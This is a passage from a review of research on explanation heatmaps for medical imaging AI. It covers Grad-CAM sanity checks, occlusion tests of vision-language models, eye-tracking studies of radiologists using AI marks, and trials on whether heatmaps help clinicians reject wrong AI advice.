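$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}f_k(x,y)=b_c+\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)$$

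where $z_c$ is the score for class $c$, $M_c$ is the map, and $b_c$ is a constant that the network learned, called the bias. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is not a second, independent measurement that could confirm the score. It is the same evidence spread out over the image. A doctor who sees a probability of 95% and a strong map next to it has one piece of evidence, much as a shopper who reads the total on a receipt learns nothing more about the total by adding up the items.

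The items can still matter, because the sum fixes only the amount of evidence and not its place. Take a grid of 2 by 2 cells, a bias of zero and a score of 2. The four cells must then add up to 8:

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps come with the same score and the same confidence, but only the first marks a specific place. If correct reports tended to come with maps like the first and false alarms with maps like the second, the map would be useful in addition to the score. For flags at these three sites, that was mostly not the case. Chapagai and colleagues suggest this is because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that evidence lies in the chest just as real evidence does.

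The map a doctor sees contains even less information than the full map. Grad-CAM removes the negative cells, so the remaining cells no longer add up to the score. Software also usually scales the colours to each map's own maximum, so a doubtful finding can look as red as a certain one.

### Resetting the network

None of this shows whether the map depends on what the network learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo's group proposed a check for this in *Sanity checks for saliency maps*. The researcher computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces some of the learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. The altered network can no longer recognize the disease, so if the map barely changes, it can't explain what the trained network had learned, however well it fits the anatomy. Some attribution methods fail this check. Their maps mostly trace edges and contrasts in the image,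 and on a chest X-ray those edges outline the ribs, heart and diaphragm, so the maps look medically meaningful to anyone who knows the anatomy.

Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied similar checks to medical images in 2021. They also tested repeatability, or whether two separately trained networks with the same design produce similar maps for the same image. This matters to hospitals because developers retrain their products. If the map moves from the lung to the collarbone after an update that leaves the diagnosis unchanged, either the new network uses different evidence or at least one of the maps is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues, summarising this research, report that several methods failed tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability.

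Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in their own study. After they reset the final layer, the new maps barely correlated with the old ones (0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer). Passing shows little, however, because Grad-CAM would also pass on a network that had learned to recognise the hospital from the texture of the image. Resetting the weights would destroy that knowledge too. The three attribution methods also disagreed about the same trained network. The enrichment of its LIME maps correlated only weakly with that of its Grad-CAM and SHAP maps. All three methods are meant to show what influenced the output, so when they disagree, at least one must be misleading.

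### Covering the image patch by patch

A more direct test changes the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied vision-language models, whose answers often come with an attention map as the explanation. They divided each X-ray into 16 by 16 patches and covered one patch at a time with grey. For every patch they recorded

$$\delta=m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{covered}}$$

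where $m$ is the margin by which the model preferred its answer. If the margin is 2.0 on the complete X-ray and 1.2 with one patch of the heart covered, $\delta$ is 0.8 for that patch, and the model relied on it to some extent. If covering a shoulder leaves the margin at 2.0, $\delta$ is zero. After 256 repetitions, the values form a causal map of the places that affected the answer.

They then ranked the patches by attention and by causal effect, and correlated the two rankings. A faithful attention map would produce a correlation well above zero. The table also shows how much of each map fell inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the disease.

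| Model | Correlation of attention with causal effect | Causal effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned throughout | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that the first three correlations are negative and that chance cannot explain them, but these correlations are very small. Squaring −0.098 gives 0.01, so attention accounts for about 1% of the variation in causal effect. On a second dataset, the Hanoi X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. It seems safest to conclude that attention was nearly unrelated to what affected the answer, rather than that the models attended to the wrong places. Attention may fail as a guide partly because a transformer mixes information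 between patches. By the middle layers, the numbers stored for a blank corner may contain information about the heart.

Comparing the last two columns shows that MedGemma's answers depended on the marked disease more than its attention maps would suggest, so a doctor who judged the model by its maps would have underestimated it. The error goes the other way with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. A fifth of its attention fell inside the box, but covering the patches there had comparatively little effect.

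LLaVA-RAD is the only model in the table whose attention correlated positively with its causal map, and the correlation was slight. It is still the least reassuring of the four models, because the image hardly affected its answers. It gave the same answer without any image in 99.1% of cases.

### Whether classifiers passed where these models failed

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers through part of the same procedure as controls. They report that both passed, and infer that the problem is in the heatmaps of vision-language models and not in the tests, but their figures support a weaker contrast between the two kinds of model than this suggests.

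On the Stanford outlines, one of the classifiers had a reported hit rate of 37.5% in the pointing game. The best attention method for MedGemma weights attention by its effect on the output, and it reached 44% to 51%. The classifier placed 20.9% of its map's total value inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for a fine-tuned MedGemma using plain attention. By these absolute scores, the classifier did no better than the MedGemma models that supposedly failed.

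The claim that the classifiers passed rests instead on a comparison with shuffled maps. Both classifiers' maps scored better than shuffled ones on every measure, by a margin too consistent to be chance. But the MedGemma maps also scored better than shuffled maps. In the pointing game, the classifier's lead over shuffled maps was 12.5 percentage points, and one version of MedGemma had a lead of 17.1. In another test, Sadanandan and Behzadan gradually revealed the image in the order of the heatmap's values and measured how quickly the model recovered its answer. The classifier scored 0.690 with its own map and 0.666 with a random order, a difference of 0.024. The differences for the vision-language models were at most 0.024, which Sadanandan and Behzadan count as a failure.

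The researchers also don't report the correlation between heatmap and causal map for the classifiers, so we can't tell whether a correlation of −0.1 is unusually bad or typical of heatmaps in this test. The contrast is clearer in a different dataset, where the original MedGemma gave less attention to the radiologists' boxes (3.7%) than to boxes the researchers placed at random far from the disease (5.2%). But they didn't report that comparison for the classifiers either.

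The grey patches are another reason for caution, because grey can look like an opacity over dark, healthy lung. Covering healthy lung might therefore strengthen an answer of "yes, pneumonia". Covering a real opacity replaces one pale area with another, so it might change the answer very little. The causal map could then give the disease a lower value than the healthy tissue around it, and a good heatmap would correlate negatively with it. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fillings and found no positive correlation with any of them, which makes this explanation less likely.

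Changing the filling doesn't help with large findings, though. An enlarged heart spans dozens of the 256 patches. Covering one of them leaves its outline easy to recognise, so the margin hardly changes even if the model relied only on the heart. Covering the entire marked region at once avoids this problem.

### Evidence outside the outline

A low localisation score doesn't prove that a classifier used the wrong evidence, because the radiologist's outline may leave out relevant evidence. Heart failure shows in the size of the heart, the blood vessels and fluid at the base of the lungs. If a radiologist outlines only the fluid, a classifier that recognised heart failure from all three signs would score lower for using the heart and blood vessels.

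Radiologists don't depend entirely on the marked region either. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit that covered either the relevant region of an X-ray or an irrelevant one, and counted how often a correct answer changed. One radiologist answered 81% of 80 questions correctly. Covering the relevant region changed only 23% of those correct answers, and covering a corner of the image changed 6%. The radiologist may have used signs elsewhere in the chest, recognised the edges of a large finding around the covered area, or guessed correctly from the question. A model that keeps three out of four correct answers when the relevant region is covered is therefore similar to an expert in this respect.

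A score at the zero end of the scale can mean that the model doesn't use the image at all. A version of MedGemma that receives only text answered 84% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the radiologist, and its answers never changed when the researchers covered part of the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* warns against taking accuracy as proof that a model uses the image, since the name of the finding in the question can be enough for a good guess. Heatmaps aren't proof either, because software can draw an attention map for a model that ignores the X-ray, and the map may even highlight the heart.

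Evidence outside the outline can also be a shortcut. In *Cross-modal triage network*, the experts gave 26.7% of the heatmaps the lowest grade, mostly because they highlighted hardware such as pacemaker leads. A pacemaker is relevant because the patient probably has a heart problem, and a cardiologist might mention it. But a model that rates X-rays as urgent whenever it detects a wire will flag stable patients and miss sick ones who have no device. The heatmap can't show whether the model combined the wire with other evidence or relied on it alone. Removing the wire from the image and rerunning the model would be a much better test.

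Such tests don't need a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan also examined CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model that doesn't expose the attention weights they used to make heatmaps for the other models. They covered the whole box that a radiologist had drawn around the disease, then covered a random area of the same size, and compared the effects on the model's margin. On the Hanoi X-rays, covering the disease had a much larger effect, by 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with a blur, so the grey colour didn't cause the difference. This suggests that the model depended on the marked disease in those images. On Spanish X-rays from the PadChest dataset, the difference was 0.04, which is compatible with no difference and gives no clear sign that the model depended on the disease there.

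## How AI marks change clinicians' looking and effort

A heatmap can save a radiologist work or add to it, whether or not it shows which parts of the image the model used. To study how AI marks affect reading, researchers have tracked clinicians' eyes as they read the same images with and without the marks. The marks in these studies were mostly circles, boxes or outlines, which are easier to interpret than a heatmap's patches of colour.

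Supporters of overlays expect them to reduce how much radiologists have to search. A mark could prevent search errors, in which the radiologist's gaze never comes near a nodule. In the Radiological Society of North America news article *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, breast-screening researcher Jessie Gommers describes AI marks as visual cues that guide radiologists to suspicious areas.

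Sceptics reply that a mark gives the reader one more thing to look at, interpret and decide whether to believe, and that the reader may neglect the rest of the image. Both sides could be right about the same reading, because finding a spot and judging it are different tasks. If marks reduce searching, readers should reach the disease sooner. If marks need interpreting, readers should spend longer on the marked spot, and if marks narrow attention, readers should look at less of the image.

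### Measuring the burden

Interpretive burden is the looking, checking and judging a clinician must do to reach a diagnosis, including making sense of the AI's output. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use several proxies.

Reading time matters most to a busy hospital, but it doesn't measure how hard the clinician worked. The average time can also stay the same while easy cases get faster and hard ones slower. Researchers often treat a high number of fixations as a sign of mental effort, or cognitive load, because people look back and forth more when they are unsure. But the number also rises when there is more on the screen. For example, a sentence of explanation takes several fixations to read, even if it is easy to understand.

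Coverage is the share of the image that lay close to the reader's gaze. When coverage falls, the reader may have skipped tissue that needed checking, or only tissue that didn't. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also shrink in bright light, so a colourful overlay on a dark X-ray could change their size without making the task easier. The studies of AI marks described below report fixations and times instead.

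Clinicians can also rate their own effort. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, warn that ratings of confidence and trust can reflect what participants think is expected of them, and ratings of effort probably have the same weakness. Such ratings are more convincing when other measures agree with them. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) combined surveys with eye tracking to compare three ways of reporting on bedside chest X-rays: free text, a structured form, and a structured form that AI had already filled in. When reporting was more efficient, radiologists spent less time on the image and the report, and their survey answers also suggested less strain. They also looked less with the structured form alone, so the AI may not explain the whole reduction. The AI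 also added text to the report, which can save work without any mark on the image.

### Scored marks on mammograms

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They read the mammograms with and without Transpara, a commercial AI product, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

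The product assigns the whole examination a risk category and can also mark suspicious regions. A diamond marks calcifications (specks of calcium), and a circle marks a lump or other soft-tissue lesion. Each mark has a score beside it from 1 to 100, with 100 for the highest likelihood of cancer. These marks are not attribution maps. A Grad-CAM map, for example, gives neither a cancer score for each region nor the type of abnormality.

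| Average | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Time until gaze reached the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Share of breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |

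With the AI, the radiologists had a higher AUC, looked at the lesion for a second longer, and covered about a seventh less area with their eyes. All three changes were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the radiologists searched more efficiently, spending more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.

The marks did not help the radiologists reach the cancer sooner, though, which is the main benefit one would expect from a visual cue. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes a likely explanation from the paper. The marks appeared only after the radiologists clicked a button, and the radiologists seem to have done their usual search first. After clicking, they looked mainly at the marked regions. On this account, the marks served as a second check on places the radiologists had often looked at already.

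The lower coverage with AI is not alarming in itself. Gommers and colleagues counted everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation as covered, and even without AI this was only 11.1% of the breast, so radiologists must have judged most of the tissue with peripheral vision in both conditions. They also missed fewer cancers with AI (115 of 900 readings, compared with 165 without it), although this difference was just short of statistical significance. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade summary of the study, reports that search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly. It is therefore unclear whether the AI mainly helped radiologists find cancers or recognise those they were already looking at.

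According to the same summary, reading time fell for examinations the AI rated low-risk and rose for the riskier ones. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to reading time in a clinic, where the mix of examinations may differ. If the AI saved three seconds on every low-risk examination and added six to every other one, the average reading would be 1.5 seconds longer in a test with equal numbers of both, but about 2.5 seconds shorter in a screening programme where 95% of examinations are low-risk. The saving would come as much from the AI's risk rating as from its marks, since a low-risk examination may have little to mark.

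The high number of cancers may have affected the radiologists' behaviour too. In an editorial on the study, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School wrote that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, and that readers are more likely to miss disease when it is rare. Radiologists who expect cancer in half of patients may search each mammogram more thoroughly than they would in ordinary screening, where almost all patients are healthy.

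Wolfe thinks AI could save more work by sorting mammograms than by marking them. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, he pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. With a suitable threshold, it would have flagged every cancer and cleared half of the normal examinations without anyone reading them. But that threshold is easy to pick once the answers are known, and a system that catches all 75 cancers in one test could still miss about 4% in the long run.

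### Boxes visible from the start

Marks shown from the start do seem to help clinicians find abnormalities faster. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied neurologists) asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules on 180 chest X-rays, once with boxes and once without. (CAD, or computer-aided detection, is the older name for software that marks suspicious places.) The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate a product with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists these figures.

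On the X-rays where a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes. They then looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray as a whole. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of bowel CT scans in which marks also drew readers to polyps sooner and led them to spend more time on the scans.

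With boxes, the radiologists' gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, whereas coverage fell in the mammography study. They may have kept looking after checking a box because they knew the software would miss a fifth of the nodules. Radiologists who trust a product more might stop sooner.

All three radiologists read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so practice may have made the unaided readings faster, which could account for part of the 4.9-second difference. Practice can't easily explain why they reached the nodule earlier with boxes, because it should have helped them find nodules faster in the second session, but they were slower then.

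### Explanations added to a verdict

The mammography and chest X-ray studies compared AI with no AI, so they can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They showed each of 76 dermatologists 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw each image with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and diagnoses with an explanation, which named the features that counted towards the diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

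Dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. With 16 images each, the average gain is less than half a lesion per dermatologist.

Two organisations involved in the study give opposite accounts of how the explanations affected the dermatologists' effort. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) claims in a press release, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists* (2025), that explanations lowered effort in difficult cases and reduced fatigue. RealEye, whose webcam software tracked most of the participants, says in *When Eye-tracking Meets AI in Dermatology* (2024) that explanations tended to increase cognitive load.

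The fixation counts in the paper support RealEye's account. Dermatologists' average number of fixations per image rose with explanations, from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the AI and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. The increase appeared both in the webcam group and among the 25 dermatologists who wore a more precise eye tracker. The order of the phases is unlikely to explain it, since people who half-remember an image should need fewer looks at it.

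DKFZ's claim probably rests on a different result. Chanda and colleagues scored each image's difficulty by how much the dermatologists disagreed about it, and correlated this score with the number of fixations. The correlation was 0.14 without explanations and 0.01 with them, so the dermatologists no longer looked more at difficult images than at easy ones. This could happen because they looked more at easy images, not less at difficult ones. For example, if explanations raised the number of fixations on an easy lesion from 14 to 18 and left a hard one at 18, the correlation would vanish without any reduction in the dermatologists' work.

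It is doubtful that the correlation even disappeared when dermatologists saw explanations. When Chanda and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, it was 0.13 in both with explanations. In the group with the more precise tracker, it was slightly lower without explanations, at 0.11. The pooled figure near zero may result from combining two trackers that recorded very different numbers of fixations.

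RealEye is therefore right that the dermatologists looked more, but some of the extra fixations may have come from reading the explanations, and that reading was not necessarily a strain. Chanda and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce the load but perhaps redirected it towards understanding the AI's reasons.

The added looking was also modest. On average, clinicians made about 2.5 more fixations per image when shown explanations. At the study's average of 0.309 seconds per fixation, that is 0.8 seconds per image, or about 12 seconds for all 16. If the explanations caused both the extra looking and the extra accuracy, each additional correct diagnosis took roughly half a minute of extra looking.

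However, the explanations did not reduce the extra looking that came with disagreement. Dermatologists made 5.4 more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, and 6.0 more when they were also shown explanations. Confusing lesions may account for some of this extra looking, because they make people both look longer and disagree more.

The number of explanations shown probably matters too. In an earlier study by the same group, the AI displayed every explanation it generated, including low-confidence ones, and participants' accuracy did not improve significantly. In the newer study, it displayed only the explanation with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the earlier display may have confused people, but in that study participants also had more tasks to do and the AI was less accurate.

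### Misses outside the marks

The worry that marks draw attention away from the rest of the image is older than current AI products. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), 47 people without medical training searched noisy images for a target, some with the help of simulated computer marks, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall, but they looked at less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than people who searched without marks.

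In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify a target rather than find it. They brought no benefit, but they also didn't significantly increase misses of unmarked targets, even though people again looked at less of the image. Reduced coverage therefore doesn't always lead to more misses, so the lower coverage that Gommers and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that readers missed more.

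Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem with mammograms, where people were more likely to misidentify a mass if it lay outside the computer's prompt.

Experienced clinicians can also show automation bias. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British national breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 mammography cases without AI and, six weeks later, with marks from a product called Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

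Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found about ten without AI but only five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Practice should have improved the second reading, so the order of the rounds does not explain the drop. Readers apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was wrong.

The readers' eye movements changed far less than their decisions. On cases with a missed cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, or about two fewer per minute. Such a small change can hardly explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and then decided against reporting them, although a fixation rate alone doesn't show where they looked.

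For healthy women with a false mark, specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so readers cleared more of them. Taib and colleagues' display showed a mark whenever the score was at least 10 out of 100, and a low score next to a suspicious-looking spot may have reassured readers. Familiarity with the cases could also explain the rise. If the scores reassured readers, the same marks without numbers could have had a quite different effect.

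Clinicians also differ in how they respond to a missing mark, as the small chest X-ray study illustrates. Twelve of its X-rays contained a nodule but no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules unaided but only two when reading with boxes, while the other two radiologists found slightly more with boxes than without. Together, the three found 20 out of a possible 36 without boxes and 17 with them, so the combined result shows only a modest decline even though one reader depended heavily on the boxes. That radiologist was also by far the quickest, taking a median of 5.2 seconds on correctly marked X-rays, against more than 13 seconds for each of the others. Reading time alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well the software worked for this radiologist.

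### Which work fell and which rose

The balance of work saved and work added depends on the display:

| Display | What fell | What rose |
|---|---|---|
| Scored marks on request, with a risk category (Gommers and colleagues) | Share of the breast covered; reading time for low-risk examinations | Time on the lesion; reading time for riskier examinations |
| Boxes shown from the start (Matsumoto and colleagues) | Time to reach the nodule | Time on the nodule; total reading time; share of the lungs covered |
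| Named features and outlines, added to a diagnosis (Chanda and colleagues) | No clear reduction | Number of fixations |

AI marks helped radiologists find lesions faster only when the marks were visible from the start. In both studies that measured time on the lesion, radiologists looked at it longer with the marks. That extra time is often useful on a real cancer but would be wasted on a false mark. The time measurements for boxes come only from correct boxes, so they don't show how long radiologists spend on false ones.

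None of these studies separates the effect of a heatmap from the effect of the AI's verdict. In the studies by Gommers, Matsumoto and Taib, the marks were verdicts, since a circle with a score or a box around a spot means the software flagged it as suspicious. Chanda and colleagues made the right comparison by adding an explanation to the verdict, but their explanation named the relevant feature in words and outlined it. A Grad-CAM map is blurred and has no labels, so clinicians probably have more to interpret. To measure that extra work, researchers would have to show every reader the same diagnosis and score, and add the heatmap for only some of the readings.

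## Do heatmaps help clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice?

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed readers of chest X-rays the AI's verdict in every case and a heatmap in only some, to separate the heatmap's effect from the verdict's. Readers took an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the verdict alone and 39.6 seconds with a Grad-CAM heatmap added. That adds six minutes a day for someone who reads 100 X-rays. The extra time would be worthwhile if the heatmap helped readers tell the AI's correct verdicts from its mistakes, but not if it only made them agree with the AI more often.

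### Why average accuracy is not enough

An explanation can change clinicians' accuracy in one direction when the AI is right and in the other when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the net effect is

$$\text{net effect}=p\,G-(1-p)\,L$$

where $G$ is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI is right, and $L$ is the loss when it is wrong.

A map could contain no information but look impressive enough that clinicians accept ten percentage points more of all advice, right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, an accepted answer is right whenever the advice is right and wrong whenever it is wrong, so $G$ and $L$ are both 10. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the net effect is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. In a trial, the map would make clinicians more accurate, but a note telling them to trust the AI could do the same. If the AI were right only half the time,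 the same map would have no net effect.

If a map helps clinicians judge the advice, they accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, so $G$ is positive and $L$ is zero or less. A study can detect this only if it includes enough wrong advice.

Surveys of trust have the same weakness as average accuracy. They don't show whether clinicians trusted correct outputs or wrong ones, and extra trust helps only when the output is correct. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies. In one of them, 70% of pathologists said explanations had increased their trust.

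Trust also doesn't seem to depend much on whether the AI's reasons resemble the clinician's own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured the overlap between the features clinicians chose to support their diagnosis and those the AI named. When both had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

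### Heatmaps against text

Kayser's 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI predicted a single finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right in 70% of cases. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They saw 20 X-rays with each of four displays: the AI's prediction alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both.

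Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who had only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When 30% of the advice is wrong, a 6.2-point loss on those cases lowers average accuracy by 1.9 points. A gain of about 2.7 points on right advice would cancel this, so two displays can have the same average accuracy even if one leads to more errors when the AI is wrong.

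Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. This is a separate matter from whether the verdict was right. A map can highlight a real opacity while the AI attributes it to the wrong disease, or highlight healthy tissue although the diagnosis is correct. There are four combinations:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
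|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Can expose the mistake | Can make the mistake convincing |
| AI right | Can cast doubt on a correct verdict | Can support a correct verdict |

When the map and the verdict differed in quality, participants with a map were 4.9 points less accurate than those with no explanation. When the quality matched, participants with both map and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation and 4.5 points more accurate than those with the map alone, which implies that the map alone improved accuracy by only about 1.8 points over no explanation. The benefit of combining map and text remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other differences did not.

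Heatmaps would therefore help if poor maps usually came with wrong verdicts. In Kayser's material they did, and the researchers had to select cases to get a more even spread. This suggests that maps could be more useful in a hospital than in the experiment. But the radiologists judged each verdict before rating its map. If they accepted the verdict, they rated how correctly the map explained it, and if they rejected it, they rated how well the map marked findings that would have been relevant. Some low ratings may reflect their knowledge that the verdict was wrong, which a doctor using the software would not have. Chapagai and colleagues, who scored maps by computer without using the diagnosis, found little difference between the maps for correct and wrong flags.

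Participants ranked the text explanations first and the heatmaps last. They also judged the AI with heatmaps 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced all the advice. Their low opinion of the heatmaps may have protected them from following wrong advice. When they correctly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, which is consistent with strange heatmaps sometimes leading them to doubt the AI.

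### When the model itself is faulty

Heatmaps should be more likely to help clinicians reject wrong advice when a model repeats the same kind of mistake, because the map can show the same irrelevant feature each time. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read case descriptions (vignettes) with chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were failing, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

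The clinicians first read two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then read three vignettes with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the predictions alone or the predictions with image-based explanations.

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting could have concluded that the model was responding to age and disregarded its advice.

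These figures can be used in the sum if $p$ is the share of cases from the standard model. This is an approximation, since the standard model also makes mistakes. If half the cases come from each model, as in the experiment, AI with explanations changes accuracy by 0.5 × 4.4 − 0.5 × 9.1 = −2.35 points. The table shows the net effect, compared with no AI, for three mixes of cases from the two models.

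| Share of cases from the standard model | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.2 | −2.4 |
| 80% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| 90% | +1.5 | +3.1 |

Without explanations, the AI does more good than harm only if the standard model supplies at least 80% of cases, but with explanations 67% is enough.

The right-hand column is better in every row, but the difference between the columns is uncertain. For the biased model, Jabbour and colleagues estimated that explanations recovered 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations might have prevented more than half of the harm or slightly increased it. They conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, and the trial indeed failed to show that they did. Even with explanations, clinicians did clearly worse with the biased model than with no AI.

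### Quicker agreement with a marked place

In 2022, Paul Yi's group compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray advice in an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the diagnosis, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease next to the patient's. Each physician judged eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. The advice was simulated and radiologists produced the explanations, so the experiment tests how people react to a mark in a sensible place rather than to heatmaps from a real network.

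When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct in 92.8% of cases and physicians shown example X-rays in 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the advice was right in 75% of cases, physicians shown boxes were 5.0 points more accurate overall (0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5). The study had no group without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped or the examples may have made physicians less accurate.

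Yi's group found that physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that the boxes had their effect through automation bias in response to an explanation. A box shows the reader where to check, but it may also give the impression that somebody has already checked. Yi warned against relying too much on the computer's advice in comments to the Radiological Society of North America's news service.

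### Where heatmaps have helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* probably gives the best evidence for heatmaps. Radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed at least one lung lesion. Those who used an AI without explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 83.8% for those who used an AI with explanations. The confidence interval for the difference is 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points. This appears to be the trial that Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of post-hoc explanations.

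However, the explanations did not help the radiologists find more disease, since both groups had a detection rate of 90.4%. The gain in balanced accuracy must therefore have come from fewer false alarms, as the share of healthy images correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. If some of the false alarms that radiologists avoided came from the AI, the map may have shown that it was reacting to a blood vessel or a rib, which a radiologist can recognise at once. The overall figures don't show how often this happened, because they combine cases in which the AI was right and cases in which it was wrong.

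An earlier experiment with retinal photographs found the opposite effect when the patients were healthy. In 2019, Rory Sayres's group gave ophthalmologists a classifier's grades for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), along with integrated-gradients heatmaps. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that the ophthalmologists graded more accurately with both than with the grades alone or no help, but that accuracy fell for patients without retinopathy. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* mentions only the improvement.

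The omission matters in screening. Suppose heatmaps raise accuracy by five points for patients with the disease and lower it by two points for everyone else. Overall accuracy would then rise by 1.5 points in a test set where half the patients have the disease, but fall by 1.3 points in a screening programme where 10% do.

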